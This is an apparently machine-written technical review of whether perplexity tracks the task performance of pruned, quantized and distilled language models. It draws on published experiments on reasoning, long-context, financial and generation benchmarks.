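A small loss of reliability per step becomes a large loss over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p* to the power *t*. It completes 20 steps 82% of the time when *p* is 0.99, but only 54% of the time when *p* is 0.97. On a test of single steps, the difference would be two percentage points, which sampling error could easily hide if the test had only a few hundred questions.

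Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to give the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a level *s*:

$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The more reliable model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. The less reliable model, which is two percentage points less accurate at each step, has the same chance on a task of about 23 steps, a third as long.

The calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, that *p* stays constant, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict them. In the adding task, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, so if *p* had stayed constant, it would probably have gone many turns without a mistake. But its accuracy per turn declined, so its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half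 within 15 turns.

Self-correction can narrow the gap between the compressed model and the original, but only if the compressed model has kept the ability to correct itself. Ko and colleagues describe a solution in which Qwen3-4B's chance of success had dropped to 0.16 when it wrote "But wait", reworked its arithmetic, and brought the chance back up to 0.80. If both models catch and repair half of their errors, the compressed model's effective reliability per step rises from 0.97 to 0.985, and the original's from 0.99 to 0.995. Their chances of completing 20 steps are then 74% and 90%. If the original repairs half of its errors and the compressed model repairs none, the chances are 54% for the compressed model and 90% for the original.

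Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to applying the formula to tokens. If every token had a 1% chance of being wrong and any error were fatal, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time, and longer answers would almost never be. Models plainly do better than that. Arbuzov and colleagues propose separate error rates for a small number *k* of key tokens and for the remaining *n* – *k*:

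$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If an answer of 1,000 tokens has ten key tokens, each wrong 1% of the time, and errors elsewhere don't matter, the model succeeds 90% of the time. The uniform formula, which treats an error in any token as a failure, gives 0.004%. The paper draws on other people's results and, as it acknowledges, nobody has measured the quantities in its formula together on one test. The objection is still sound, but it doesn't make perplexity more reliable, because an average over 1,000 tokens is a poor guide to success that depends on ten of them.

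*The Coverage Principle* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. An upper limit on the average cross-entropy per token doesn't guarantee that a model will find a good answer, even if it can make many attempts and keep the best. The paper also describes the reverse case, a task on which models had a large cross-entropy but still succeeded when they could make several attempts.

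### Confidence and correctness

Perplexity rewards a model for being right, but also for having suitable confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, isolate this effect with a model that chooses between two outcomes, picks the right one with accuracy *a*, and always gives its choice the same probability *c*. When it is right, the true outcome had probability *c*. When it is wrong, the true outcome had 1 – *c*. The logarithm of its perplexity is therefore

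$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A model that is 80% accurate with a confidence of 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.90. One that is 70% accurate with a confidence of 0.70 has a perplexity of 1.84, so the less accurate model has the better score. This is because each mistake by the more confident model adds –ln 0.05, or 3.00, to the total loss, while each mistake by the other adds 1.20. Lowering the first model's confidence to 0.80, to match its accuracy, would reduce its perplexity to 1.65 without changing any of its choices.

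If we set two models' perplexities equal, we can solve for the accuracy the more confident model needs to tie. Veličković and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves. To match the cautious model above, a model with a confidence of 0.95 must be 81% accurate, and one with a confidence of 0.99 must be 87% accurate. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%.

For a model that is accurate but underconfident, the curve slopes the other way. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 has a perplexity of 1.74. If its confidence rises to 0.80 while its accuracy falls to 77%, its perplexity improves to 1.72. A compressed model could in principle benefit from either effect, by being less confident where the original was overconfident or more confident where it was underconfident.

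To see how often this happens in a real model, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and tested each one. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of –0.94, close to the ideal of –1. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident. Because perplexity was misleading on unfamiliar material, there is reason for caution when an engineer measures it on Wikipedia articles but customers use the model on other kinds of text.

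The paper's theorem concerns a simpler task, copying a string of zeros and ones. It builds on an earlier result that common kinds of transformer produce nearly the same output probabilities for two sufficiently long inputs that differ in a small enough share of their symbols and end in the same symbol. Suppose a model can confidently copy some string at any length. If we flip one bit of a very long version, the input barely changes, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The penalty for that error is limited, because computers don't let a log-probability fall to minus infinity, and the perplexity calculation divides the penalty by the length of the string. As the string grows, the perplexity of the wrong copy therefore approaches that of the right one. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, both approach 1, the best possible score.

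The proof scores each bit given the model's own earlier output rather than the correct text, so the failure doesn't depend on resetting the model to the correct text after its mistake.

Veličković and colleagues tested this on a string of zeros and on the same string with a 1 at the end. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Google's general model Gemma 3 4B, which they simply asked to copy. As the strings got longer, both models' probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings grew closer. Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes tried to end its answer early, but the trend was the same.

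The theorem assumes that the model always picks the most probable token, and it extends to random sampling only while errors remain unlikely over the whole string. It also assumes that the model can copy at least one string of every length, which real models may not be able to do. Its main limitations are that it proves that misleading inputs exist, but not how common they are or how long they must be, and that it doesn't involve a compressed model. The two-outcome formula is more useful for judging compression because it applies at any length.

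### Would a better average be enough?

If the only problem were that an average over all tokens obscures the decisive ones, averaging over just the decisive tokens would fix it. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for long texts. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* that perplexity can stay low on very long inputs because it may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text.

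Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, responded with LongPPL, which averages only over tokens that depend on distant context. A strong reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens or so. LongPPL keeps a token if two conditions hold:

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{full}}}{P_{\text{short}}}>2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln P_{\text{full}}>-2.$$

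To be selected, a token must become at least 7.4 times as probable with the full text, and its resulting probability must exceed 0.135, which excludes tokens that remain hard to guess. The program then runs the model under test on the full text and calculates its perplexity on the selected tokens alone.

Fang and colleagues compared scores on 50 government reports with the results of several models on three tests of long-text ability. A correlation near –1 is ideal, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores:

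| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | –0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by dependence on distant text | –0.43 | –0.21 | –0.17 |
| LongPPL, selected tokens only | –0.97 | –0.85 | –0.83 |

Only giving the important tokens more weight recovered little of the relation, presumably because the many unimportant tokens still dominated the sum. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also used LongPPL, and found that it fell predictably as models received more training on long texts, while RULER scores rose. They pair it with ShortPPL, which averages over tokens that distant context doesn't help to predict. If compression raised a model's LongPPL but left its ShortPPL steady, that would suggest the model had lost some of its ability to use distant text specifically.

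LongPPL is a better choice than ordinary perplexity for an engineer compressing a model for long documents. But Fang and colleagues correlated scores across different models, and LongPPL may not distinguish a model from its own compressed copy. Averaging over fewer tokens also makes the score less stable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than ten selected tokens because their scores are sometimes extreme.

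A more basic limit is that a token can determine the outcome of a chain of reasoning without depending on anything thousands of tokens back. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures for ranking styles of written reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The paper suggests that the reasoning was too short for a long-context correction to help.

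Choosing the tokens by hand is no safer. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* used paired prompts in which the words that made one version correct were known. Those words contributed more than others to the difference in perplexity between the versions, but they never accounted for all of it, and on two grammar tests they explained at most half.

Even with a perfect choice of tokens, the model would still read a correct prefix before each one, and its score would still depend on its confidence as well as its accuracy. Shen and colleagues avoid the supplied prefix by having the small model write its own solution. They then average its 100 largest disagreements with the stronger model. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, a wrong solution had a higher average than a right one in 85% of random pairs. This average is a useful warning sign, but it misorders the remaining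 pairs, and it requires the model to write out its answers anyway.

Ko and colleagues' method finds decisive tokens more directly, but it took 4,047 GPU hours for 1,610 combinations of model and problem, or about two and a half hours each. Having both models answer the problem and marking their answers takes far less computing time.

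## Pruned and quantized models: where perplexity ranks them correctly and where it does not

Jaiswal and colleagues were the first to check systematically whether perplexity reflects the damage from compression. In 2023, they pruned and quantized Vicuna, a family of open chatbots with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights, and ran the compressed models through a set of tests they named LLM-KICK. Perplexity hardly changed until they had removed 45% to 60% of the weights, but the models' ability to answer factual questions failed at 30% to 35%.

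### The LLM-KICK experiments

Jaiswal and colleagues pruned models with SparseGPT, with Wanda, and by simply removing the weights closest to zero. They quantized models with GPTQ. They didn't retrain any model afterward, so the scores reflect the effects of compression alone.

Some of the tests depended on knowledge stored in the weights. FreebaseQA asks trivia questions that the model must answer in its own words, and MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in more than 50 subjects. Other tests supplied the knowledge in the model's input, either as documents that contained the answer to a trivia question or as news articles to summarize. Another test used 80 multi-turn conversations, which GPT-4 rated.

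On FreebaseQA, several pruned models stayed within the 5% tolerance until they had lost 20% to 25% of their weights, and then their scores fell steeply. Pruning in fixed patterns such as 2:4 did more damage and could reduce the score by half or more. MMLU scores fell outside the tolerance at a similar point but declined more gradually. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the slower decline to MMLU's multiple-choice format, since choosing a listed answer is easier than producing one.

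The models did much better when the input contained the facts. With documents to read, the 7-billion-weight Vicuna stayed within the tolerance up to about 40% pruning and the 13-billion-weight one up to about 50%. Summaries also held up well, although their quality fell faster for longer articles. Pruning had therefore removed many stored facts but left most of the ability to find an answer in a text. WikiText perplexity can't distinguish the loss of stored facts from the loss of that ability.

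Perplexity was also a poor guide to whether pruning was worth doing. Jaiswal and colleagues pruned the 13-billion-weight Vicuna until it had as many weights as the 7-billion-weight version. The pruned model scored between 31.7% and 46.3% on MMLU, depending on the pruning method, while the unpruned smaller model scored 46.7%.

LLM-KICK has two main limitations. All the models come from one family, and the researchers judged from the curves that perplexity was flat, without calculating how closely it followed the task scores.

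In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found a clearer rise in perplexity with a newer model, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing half of its weights with SparseGPT raised WikiText perplexity from 7.22 to 9.57. But they confirmed that pruning does more harm than quantization, and that a single perplexity figure can hide very unequal damage to different tasks.

Later work also casts doubt on one of LLM-KICK's quantization findings. Jaiswal and colleagues reported that even 8-bit quantization reduced the FreebaseQA score by 8% to 10%. Jin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models*, found practically no loss at 8 bits. A 7-billion-weight Qwen chat model averaged 57.1% on five tests before quantization and 57.2% after. The disagreement may come from the task, because none of the five tests was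 FreebaseQA, and Jaiswal and colleagues themselves found the 8-bit Vicuna-7B within tolerance on MMLU.

### Removing whole layers

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the damage from deleting entire layers could be repaired with one 80 GB graphics processor. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained each pruned model on answers generated by its original version. They mainly removed either the layers whose output was most similar to their input or the last layers.

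After compression, Llama-3.1-8B retained nearly 90% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood ranking, but only 63.4% on four tests that required written output. Those four tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), programming and summarization.

The retraining data might have been too general to restore mathematics, so the researchers also retrained models on GSM8K's own training problems, updating every weight. The pruned Llama model rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original model. The pruned Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the original, and the pruned Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The retrained scores are the highest each model reached during retraining, so they may overstate the recovery.

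Pruning also damaged the models' basic arithmetic. In one GSM8K solution, a pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying six eggs a day, then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. To test arithmetic on its own, Shrestha and colleagues used problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6", whose answer is a single digit, and checked only whether the model gave the highest probability to the correct first token. Across three model families, accuracy averaged 72.5% before pruning, 29% after it and 51.1% after retraining.

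This result limits how much accumulating errors can explain. The model is given a correct problem and predicts one token, so it fails without any earlier mistakes of its own to build on. Perplexity would reflect this loss if the test text contained enough arithmetic, but encyclopedia articles contain very little.

Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen model and 100 from the retrained one. Pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors barely changed, at 67 and 66. Because the retrained model gets far more problems wrong in total, it also makes many more logic errors, so the similar counts don't show that it reasons as well as before.

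Much more retraining may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and then distilling from the original on about 94 billion tokens. After some further retraining, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and still hadn't recovered its single-token arithmetic. They treat this as only suggestive because Minitron differs from their own models in many ways.

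#### Choosing layers by perplexity

An engineer could also prune a model by deleting the layers whose removal raises perplexity least. Shrestha and colleagues reproduce results from Lu and colleagues (2024), who tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and then retrained it. The model retained 95% of its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, but only 50% on MMLU. Removing the last layers instead retained 88% on PIQA and 93% on MMLU. Perplexity was still a better guide than the size of a layer's weights, which retained only 68% on PIQA and 37% on MMLU.

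*The Perplexity Trap*, an experiment published online in January 2026, compared perplexity with reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It removed each model's 32 layers one at a time, for a total of 64 removals. After each removal, it measured WikiText perplexity and tested the model on 100 GSM8K questions.

Removing layer 11 raised Llama's perplexity the least, from 15.31 to 16.05, so an engineer going by perplexity would prune that layer first. But removing it cut the model's GSM8K score from 48% to 22%. Removing any one of the next four layers in the perplexity ranking lowered the score by 17 to 28 points. In Mistral, removing any one of the five layers that looked safest by perplexity lowered its score of 37% by 7 to 13 points. Across all layers, the rank correlation between the change in perplexity and the change in GSM8K score was –0.08 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral, so perplexity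 gave practically no indication of which layers mattered for mathematics.

Each score comes from 100 questions, so its standard error is about 5 points. A fall of 26 points is too large to be chance, but the exact order of the layers is uncertain. With only 32 layers per model, a measured correlation near zero doesn't rule out a moderate true correlation, perhaps 0.3 or 0.4. The perplexity figures also depend on unusual settings, since a perplexity of 15.31 is about twice what Ye and colleagues measured for the chat version of the same model.

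No larger study seems to have paired perplexity with GSM8K scores for each layer. The closest ones removed single layers without reporting perplexity, but they support the part of the result about mathematics. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a critical layer cut mathematics scores by 60% to 80%, while the worst losses on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 10% to 30%. Shrestha and colleagues likewise found that Llama's single-token arithmetic suffered most when they removed layers near the middle of the model, where layer 11 lies.

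The test format also matters. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. More layers mattered for MathQA than for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. But removing an early layer lowered the MathQA score by at most 6 points, or 8 under a second scoring method. Someone who tested mathematics only by ranking answer choices by likelihood could easily conclude that pruning had done little damage.

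### Quantized reasoning models, by bit width

Quantization usually preserves reasoning better than pruning does, at least down to 4 bits. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models that write long chains of reasoning, up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The tests covered competition and school mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, for the best method at each setting. The 8-bit column and the last column, which is 4-bit, both cover quantization of the weights, the intermediate values and the KV cache (the stored record of earlier tokens that attention uses).

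| Model | 8 bits throughout | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.0 | –1.4 | –10.7 | –10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.9 | +0.6 | –4.5 | –10.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +0.8 | –1.6 | –13.4 | –5.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1.0 | –1.6 | –2.8 | –4.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.6 | –0.8 | –3.2 | –2.3 |
| QwQ-32B | +1.2 | –0.1 | –2.2 | –0.8 |
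| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | +0.4 | –2.6 | –7.2 | –3.4 |

Picking the best method after seeing the scores makes the losses look smaller than an engineer should expect. The small gains at 8 bits are probably noise. The general pattern is still clear. Models lose nothing measurable at 8 bits and up to about 3 points at 4 bits, and every model loses more at 3 bits than at 4. Larger models usually lose less, but the 70-billion-weight Llama model is an exception.

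An average over tests can hide losses, just as an average over tokens can. With 3-bit GPTQ, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell by about a tenth on GSM8K, from 84.6% to 75.7%, but by more than half on the harder AIME competition problems, from 21.7% to 10.0%. Testing only on easy problems will therefore underestimate the loss on hard ones.

Liu and colleagues don't report perplexity, but Jin and colleagues measured it at the same bit widths for Qwen chat models. For the 7-billion-parameter model quantized with GPTQ, average perplexity on three texts was 11.76 at 8 bits, 12.31 at 4 bits and 15.10 at 3 bits. At 2 bits it exceeded 84,000, and the model wrote incoherent text. Perplexity ranks the bit widths correctly here, and it jumps at 3 bits, where Liu and colleagues found that reasoning became unreliable.

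At higher precision, perplexity tracks bit width less regularly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) measured perplexity for a series of llama.cpp formats. From about 6 bits down to 4, perplexity stayed close to its 8-bit value and didn't rise consistently as the number of bits fell. It usually rose clearly only at 2 bits. Accuracy was also very close to the original model's from 8 bits down to 4, and sometimes above it, so there was little real difference for perplexity to rank.

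### How closely perplexity follows task scores

Jin and colleagues make the strongest case for perplexity as a substitute for task tests. They quantized Qwen chat models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights to 4 and 3 bits, using GPTQ and SpQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits. Across 18 task measures, the correlation with average perplexity had a mean strength of 0.79. It was 0.91 for GSM8K, a test of multi-step reasoning. The weakest correlation, 0.22, was for a measure of how closely the models' one-sentence news summaries matched the reference wording.

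These correlations pool models of three sizes, however. A larger model has lower perplexity and better scores regardless of quantization, so size alone could produce much of the relation. The published averages allow a rough check within each size. Each size has four versions, which makes 18 same-size pairs in total, and the version with lower perplexity has the higher average accuracy in 16 of them. The two exceptions involve differences of 0.6 and 0.1 points. Perplexity therefore ranks these quantized models well even within a single size.

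Perplexity ranks compressed models less well when they differ in size. The 14-billion-weight model at 3 bits with SpQR and the 72-billion-weight model at 3 bits with GPTQ both have an average perplexity of 10.19, but their average accuracies are 61.4% and 66.9%. An engineer comparing only their perplexities would miss the 5.5-point difference in accuracy.

#### Correlations for different tests

Newer results suggest that the strength of the relation between perplexity and accuracy depends on the task. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, studied low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones. Using Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of many sizes, Xu found that the correlation between WikiText perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag, 0.75 on PIQA, 0.68 and 0.62 on the easy and hard parts of the ARC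 science questions, 0.45 on WinoGrande, and only 0.20 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

Xu attributes the differences partly to how the tests are scored. All six rank the listed answers by likelihood, so if compression halves the probability of every answer, the model still picks the same one. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the scoring program adds up log-probabilities over a whole sentence or phrase, so better prediction of ordinary text tends to improve results. On BoolQ, it compares the probabilities of single tokens.

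The content of the tests matters as well. HellaSwag's correct answer is usually the one that reads most naturally, so a model that predicts prose well can recognize it. WinoGrande excludes questions that a model could answer from such surface clues. In BoolQ, "yes" and "no" are equally fluent. This explanation is plausible, but six tests are too few to separate the effect of content from that of scoring, since BoolQ is unusual in both. Xu's figures also mix model sizes, and no test requires the model to write anything.

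#### Financial questions

The financial study by Ye and colleagues keeps the model fixed and changes only the compression method. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a financial sentence, and on questions that mostly require calculations from company reports and tables. The table shows the average loss in percentage points after calibration on WikiText:

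| Compression | WikiText perplexity | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | –0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit weights | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, half of weights removed | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, four of every eight removed | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

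For classification, perplexity ranks all six methods correctly. For numerical questions, it correctly places quantization ahead of pruning but misplaces GPTQ. The 0.4-point difference between GPTQ and plain rounding is too small to matter, but choosing GPTQ over AWQ would noticeably reduce accuracy. On FinQA, where the model must find figures in a report and combine them in several steps, GPTQ scored 36.9% and AWQ scored 45.8%, about 2 points above the original model.

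Some of the pruned models' loss on numerical questions came from problems generating answers, so it isn't certain that perplexity misses a decline in numerical ability specifically. Ye and colleagues scored the classification tasks from the probabilities of the labels, but had the model write its answers to the numerical questions. Pruned models often failed to stop writing. The original models reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on fewer than 4% of questions, while the worst pruned model reached it on about 45%, usually with repetitive or irrelevant reasoning.

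The cause of the loss makes little difference to someone who needs written answers. Pruning Qwen3-8B with SparseGPT lowered its scores by 3.5 points on classification and 21.5 points on numerical questions. Which loss matters depends on how the model will be used, and a single perplexity figure can't represent both.

### When calibration text resembles the test text

GPTQ's misplaced rank may be due in part to its calibration. GPTQ rounds the weights step by step and adjusts the remaining ones to keep the model's internal outputs on the calibration text close to the original's, so it best preserves the model's behavior on similar text. If the calibration text comes from WikiText's training articles and the perplexity test uses WikiText's test articles, the test can overstate how well GPTQ preserves the model overall, even if no test article appears in the calibration text.

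Quantization methods don't benefit equally from calibration text. AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors, and plain rounding doesn't use it at all. In the study by Ye and colleagues, GPTQ had clearly lower perplexity than plain rounding on WikiText (7.49 against 7.96) but scored slightly lower on numerical questions (57.2% against 57.6%). This is consistent with calibration lowering GPTQ's perplexity without improving its accuracy, but doesn't prove it, because the two methods differ in other ways.

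A cleaner test changes only the calibration text. Liu and colleagues quantized their 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model to 3-bit weights, calibrating on either WikiText or mathematical reasoning generated by the model itself. With GPTQ, the average score was 28.3% after calibration on WikiText and 38.1% after calibration on mathematics. With AWQ, the scores were 32.8% and 34.6%. Switching from WikiText to mathematics therefore moved GPTQ from behind AWQ to ahead of it. A comparison that used WikiText for both calibration and testing could not show this reversal.

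Ye and colleagues tried a similar change with FinMix, a calibration text made from training examples for their ten financial tasks. It reduced SparseGPT's loss on numerical questions from 18.3 points to about 10. Replacing WikiText with C4, another general text, gave no consistent improvement. Because FinMix has the same format as the test questions, it might make the task scores look too good, much as WikiText does for perplexity. That is acceptable if customers will ask the same kind of questions, but the scores are less informative about other uses.

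Even calibration samples from one source can produce models with similar perplexities but different abilities. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) pruned Vicuna-7B with SparseGPT ten times, each time with a different sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles. WikiText perplexity varied little (mean 12.72, standard deviation 0.18), but accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. An engineer who pruned the model once and checked only perplexity wouldn't know where in that range its accuracy fell. BoolQ also had the weakest correlation of the tests in Xu's study.

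Testing on a different text helps, but with just one unfamiliar text, an engineer can't tell a method's bias toward familiar text from a difference in how hard the texts are. *Enabling On-Device Medical AI Assistants via Input-Driven Saliency Adaptation* (2025) removed half of Gemma 7B after further training on MedQuAD, a set of medical questions. Perplexity rose from 2.89 to 4.65 on MedQuAD and from 3.64 to 6.74 on another medical set, Medical Meadow. When the researchers trained on Medical Meadow instead, perplexity still rose more on that set than on MedQuAD, so the first result may reflect a difference between the texts rather than an advantage for familiar text.

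### When a perplexity ranking can be trusted

Perplexity is most reliable for finding broken models. An evaluator can reject a 2-bit model with a perplexity of 84,000, or prefer any of the quantized financial models to the one that Wanda pruned, without running a task test. A rise this large means that the model predicts ordinary text badly, and almost every task depends on predicting it well. But a small rise doesn't guarantee that the model still performs well on tasks, as layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B shows.

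Smaller differences in perplexity can be informative if the models come from the same original and the same kind of compression. *PALS* (2026) describes a pruning variant that removes more weights from some layers than from others. At 50% pruning, this method gave lower perplexity than Wanda and retained 93.3% of the original's average accuracy on four tests, compared with 91.7% for Wanda. All four tests contributed to the gain, so perplexity and accuracy ranked the two methods the same way. But the accuracy advantage was only about one point, and on MMLU it was smaller than the change a different prompt layout can cause.

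Perplexity is a much less reliable guide when comparing different kinds of compression. Removing layer 11 raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity by 5% and lowered its GSM8K score by 26 points. AWQ raised the chat version's perplexity slightly more, by 5.5%, but lowered its score on financial calculations by only 1.7 points. The tests and settings differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that deleting a layer can remove a step needed for arithmetic but not for ordinary prose.

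For perplexity to rank models correctly, the intended use also has to resemble what perplexity measures. Perplexity agrees best with scores on tests like HellaSwag and on the financial classification tasks, where the evaluation program compares the probabilities of short answers. Jin and colleagues found on GSM8K that perplexity can also track performance on written reasoning across quantized models, but this is the most favourable result available, and differences in model size contributed to it. For recalling facts, calculating or writing long answers, an engineer should confirm the perplexity ranking on the task itself.

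The test text should come from a different source than the calibration text, not just from different passages of the same source. Measuring perplexity on two or three unrelated texts takes little compute, and if a method leads only on the text most like its calibration sample, the resemblance probably explains the lead. For pruning, the engineer should also repeat the compression with several calibration samples, because results can differ more between runs than between methods.

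Even when perplexity ranks models correctly, it doesn't show how large a rise in perplexity is safe for a given model. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models could still define rare words after 2-bit quantization. Across nine models, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. But of two models with nearly the same rise in perplexity, one lost 43.6% of its definitions and the other lost about a twelfth as many. Qwen2.5-7B lost few definitions even though its perplexity rose by 44.7%. A limit that is safe for one model, such as a 5% rise, can therefore be far too loose or needlessly strict for another.

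## Distilled models that match their teacher on likelihood but not in generation

A distilled student usually learns to match its teacher's next-token probabilities on supplied text. Perplexity is also computed from next-token probabilities on supplied text, so it mostly checks whether the training worked. A student with good perplexity may still be unable to write a correct answer.

### What a student learns to match

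Engineers setting up distillation have to decide how to measure the difference between the two models, and on which text. The standard measure is forward KL divergence, the version defined earlier, which weights each token by the teacher's probability *P*. Reverse KL divergence swaps the two models and weights each token by the student's probability *Q*:

$$ D_{\mathrm{reverse}}=\sum_{v}Q(v)\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}.$$

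Suppose the teacher gives two good continuations a probability of 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02. One student spreads its probability too widely, at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Another concentrates on a single good continuation, at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The spread-out student has the better forward KL, 0.28 against 0.59, but the concentrated student has the better reverse KL, 0.40 against 0.58. In sampling, the spread-out student produces the bad continuation 30% of the time and the concentrated student 2%. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which reverse KL heavily penalizes a student for generating what the teacher finds improbable but hardly penalizes it for giving little probability to some of the teacher's good options.

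Off-policy distillation trains the student on text fixed in advance, written by either people or the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a continuation and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every position, including those that follow the student's mistakes.

Off-policy training leaves the student open to exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) shows that in the worst case the error grows with the square of the text's length. Suppose the student differs from the teacher by at most ε per token on the teacher's text. By token *l*, the probability that it has strayed from text like the teacher's may be up to about *l*ε, and nothing in its training limits how badly it predicts from there. Over *L* tokens, the total error can reach about *L*²ε/2, compared with *L*ε on the teacher's text. If ε is 0.0001 and *L* is 1,000, these totals are 50 and 0.1.

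Real students may stay far from this limit. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on teacher-written text passed on several teachers' skills about as well as on-policy training did. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared three methods on students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights: imitating the teacher's text, reverse KL, and a mixture that included the student's own text. Average scores in mathematics and commonsense didn't differ significantly between methods, although scores on GSM8K alone did. However, the training texts had at most 256 tokens, which left little room for errors to build up. Students that scored well didn't necessarily follow their teachers' reasoning steps.

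### A gap of 0.2 points or 20.8

The best-known student that matches its teacher only on likelihood is QRWKV6-7B, which Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) made from the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *RADLADS*. A hybrid student keeps some attention layers, but they replaced every one with a layer that has a fixed-size memory. They trained the new layers to reproduce the old layers' outputs, then trained the whole model to match the teacher's probabilities on web text. The process uses at most 700 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the teacher's training data.

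Kostelec and colleagues took the published likelihood scores and had the same two models write their answers:

| Test | Teacher, likelihood | Student, likelihood | Teacher, written | Student, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | – | – | 90.2 | 17.4 |
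| HumanEval (programming) | – | – | 85.4 | 31.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | – | – | 71.4 | 46.6 |

The student trails its teacher by an average of 0.2 points when the models rank answers by likelihood and 20.8 points when they generate answers, across the four tests scored both ways. On GSM8K, the student solves fewer than one in five problems, while the teacher solves nine in ten.

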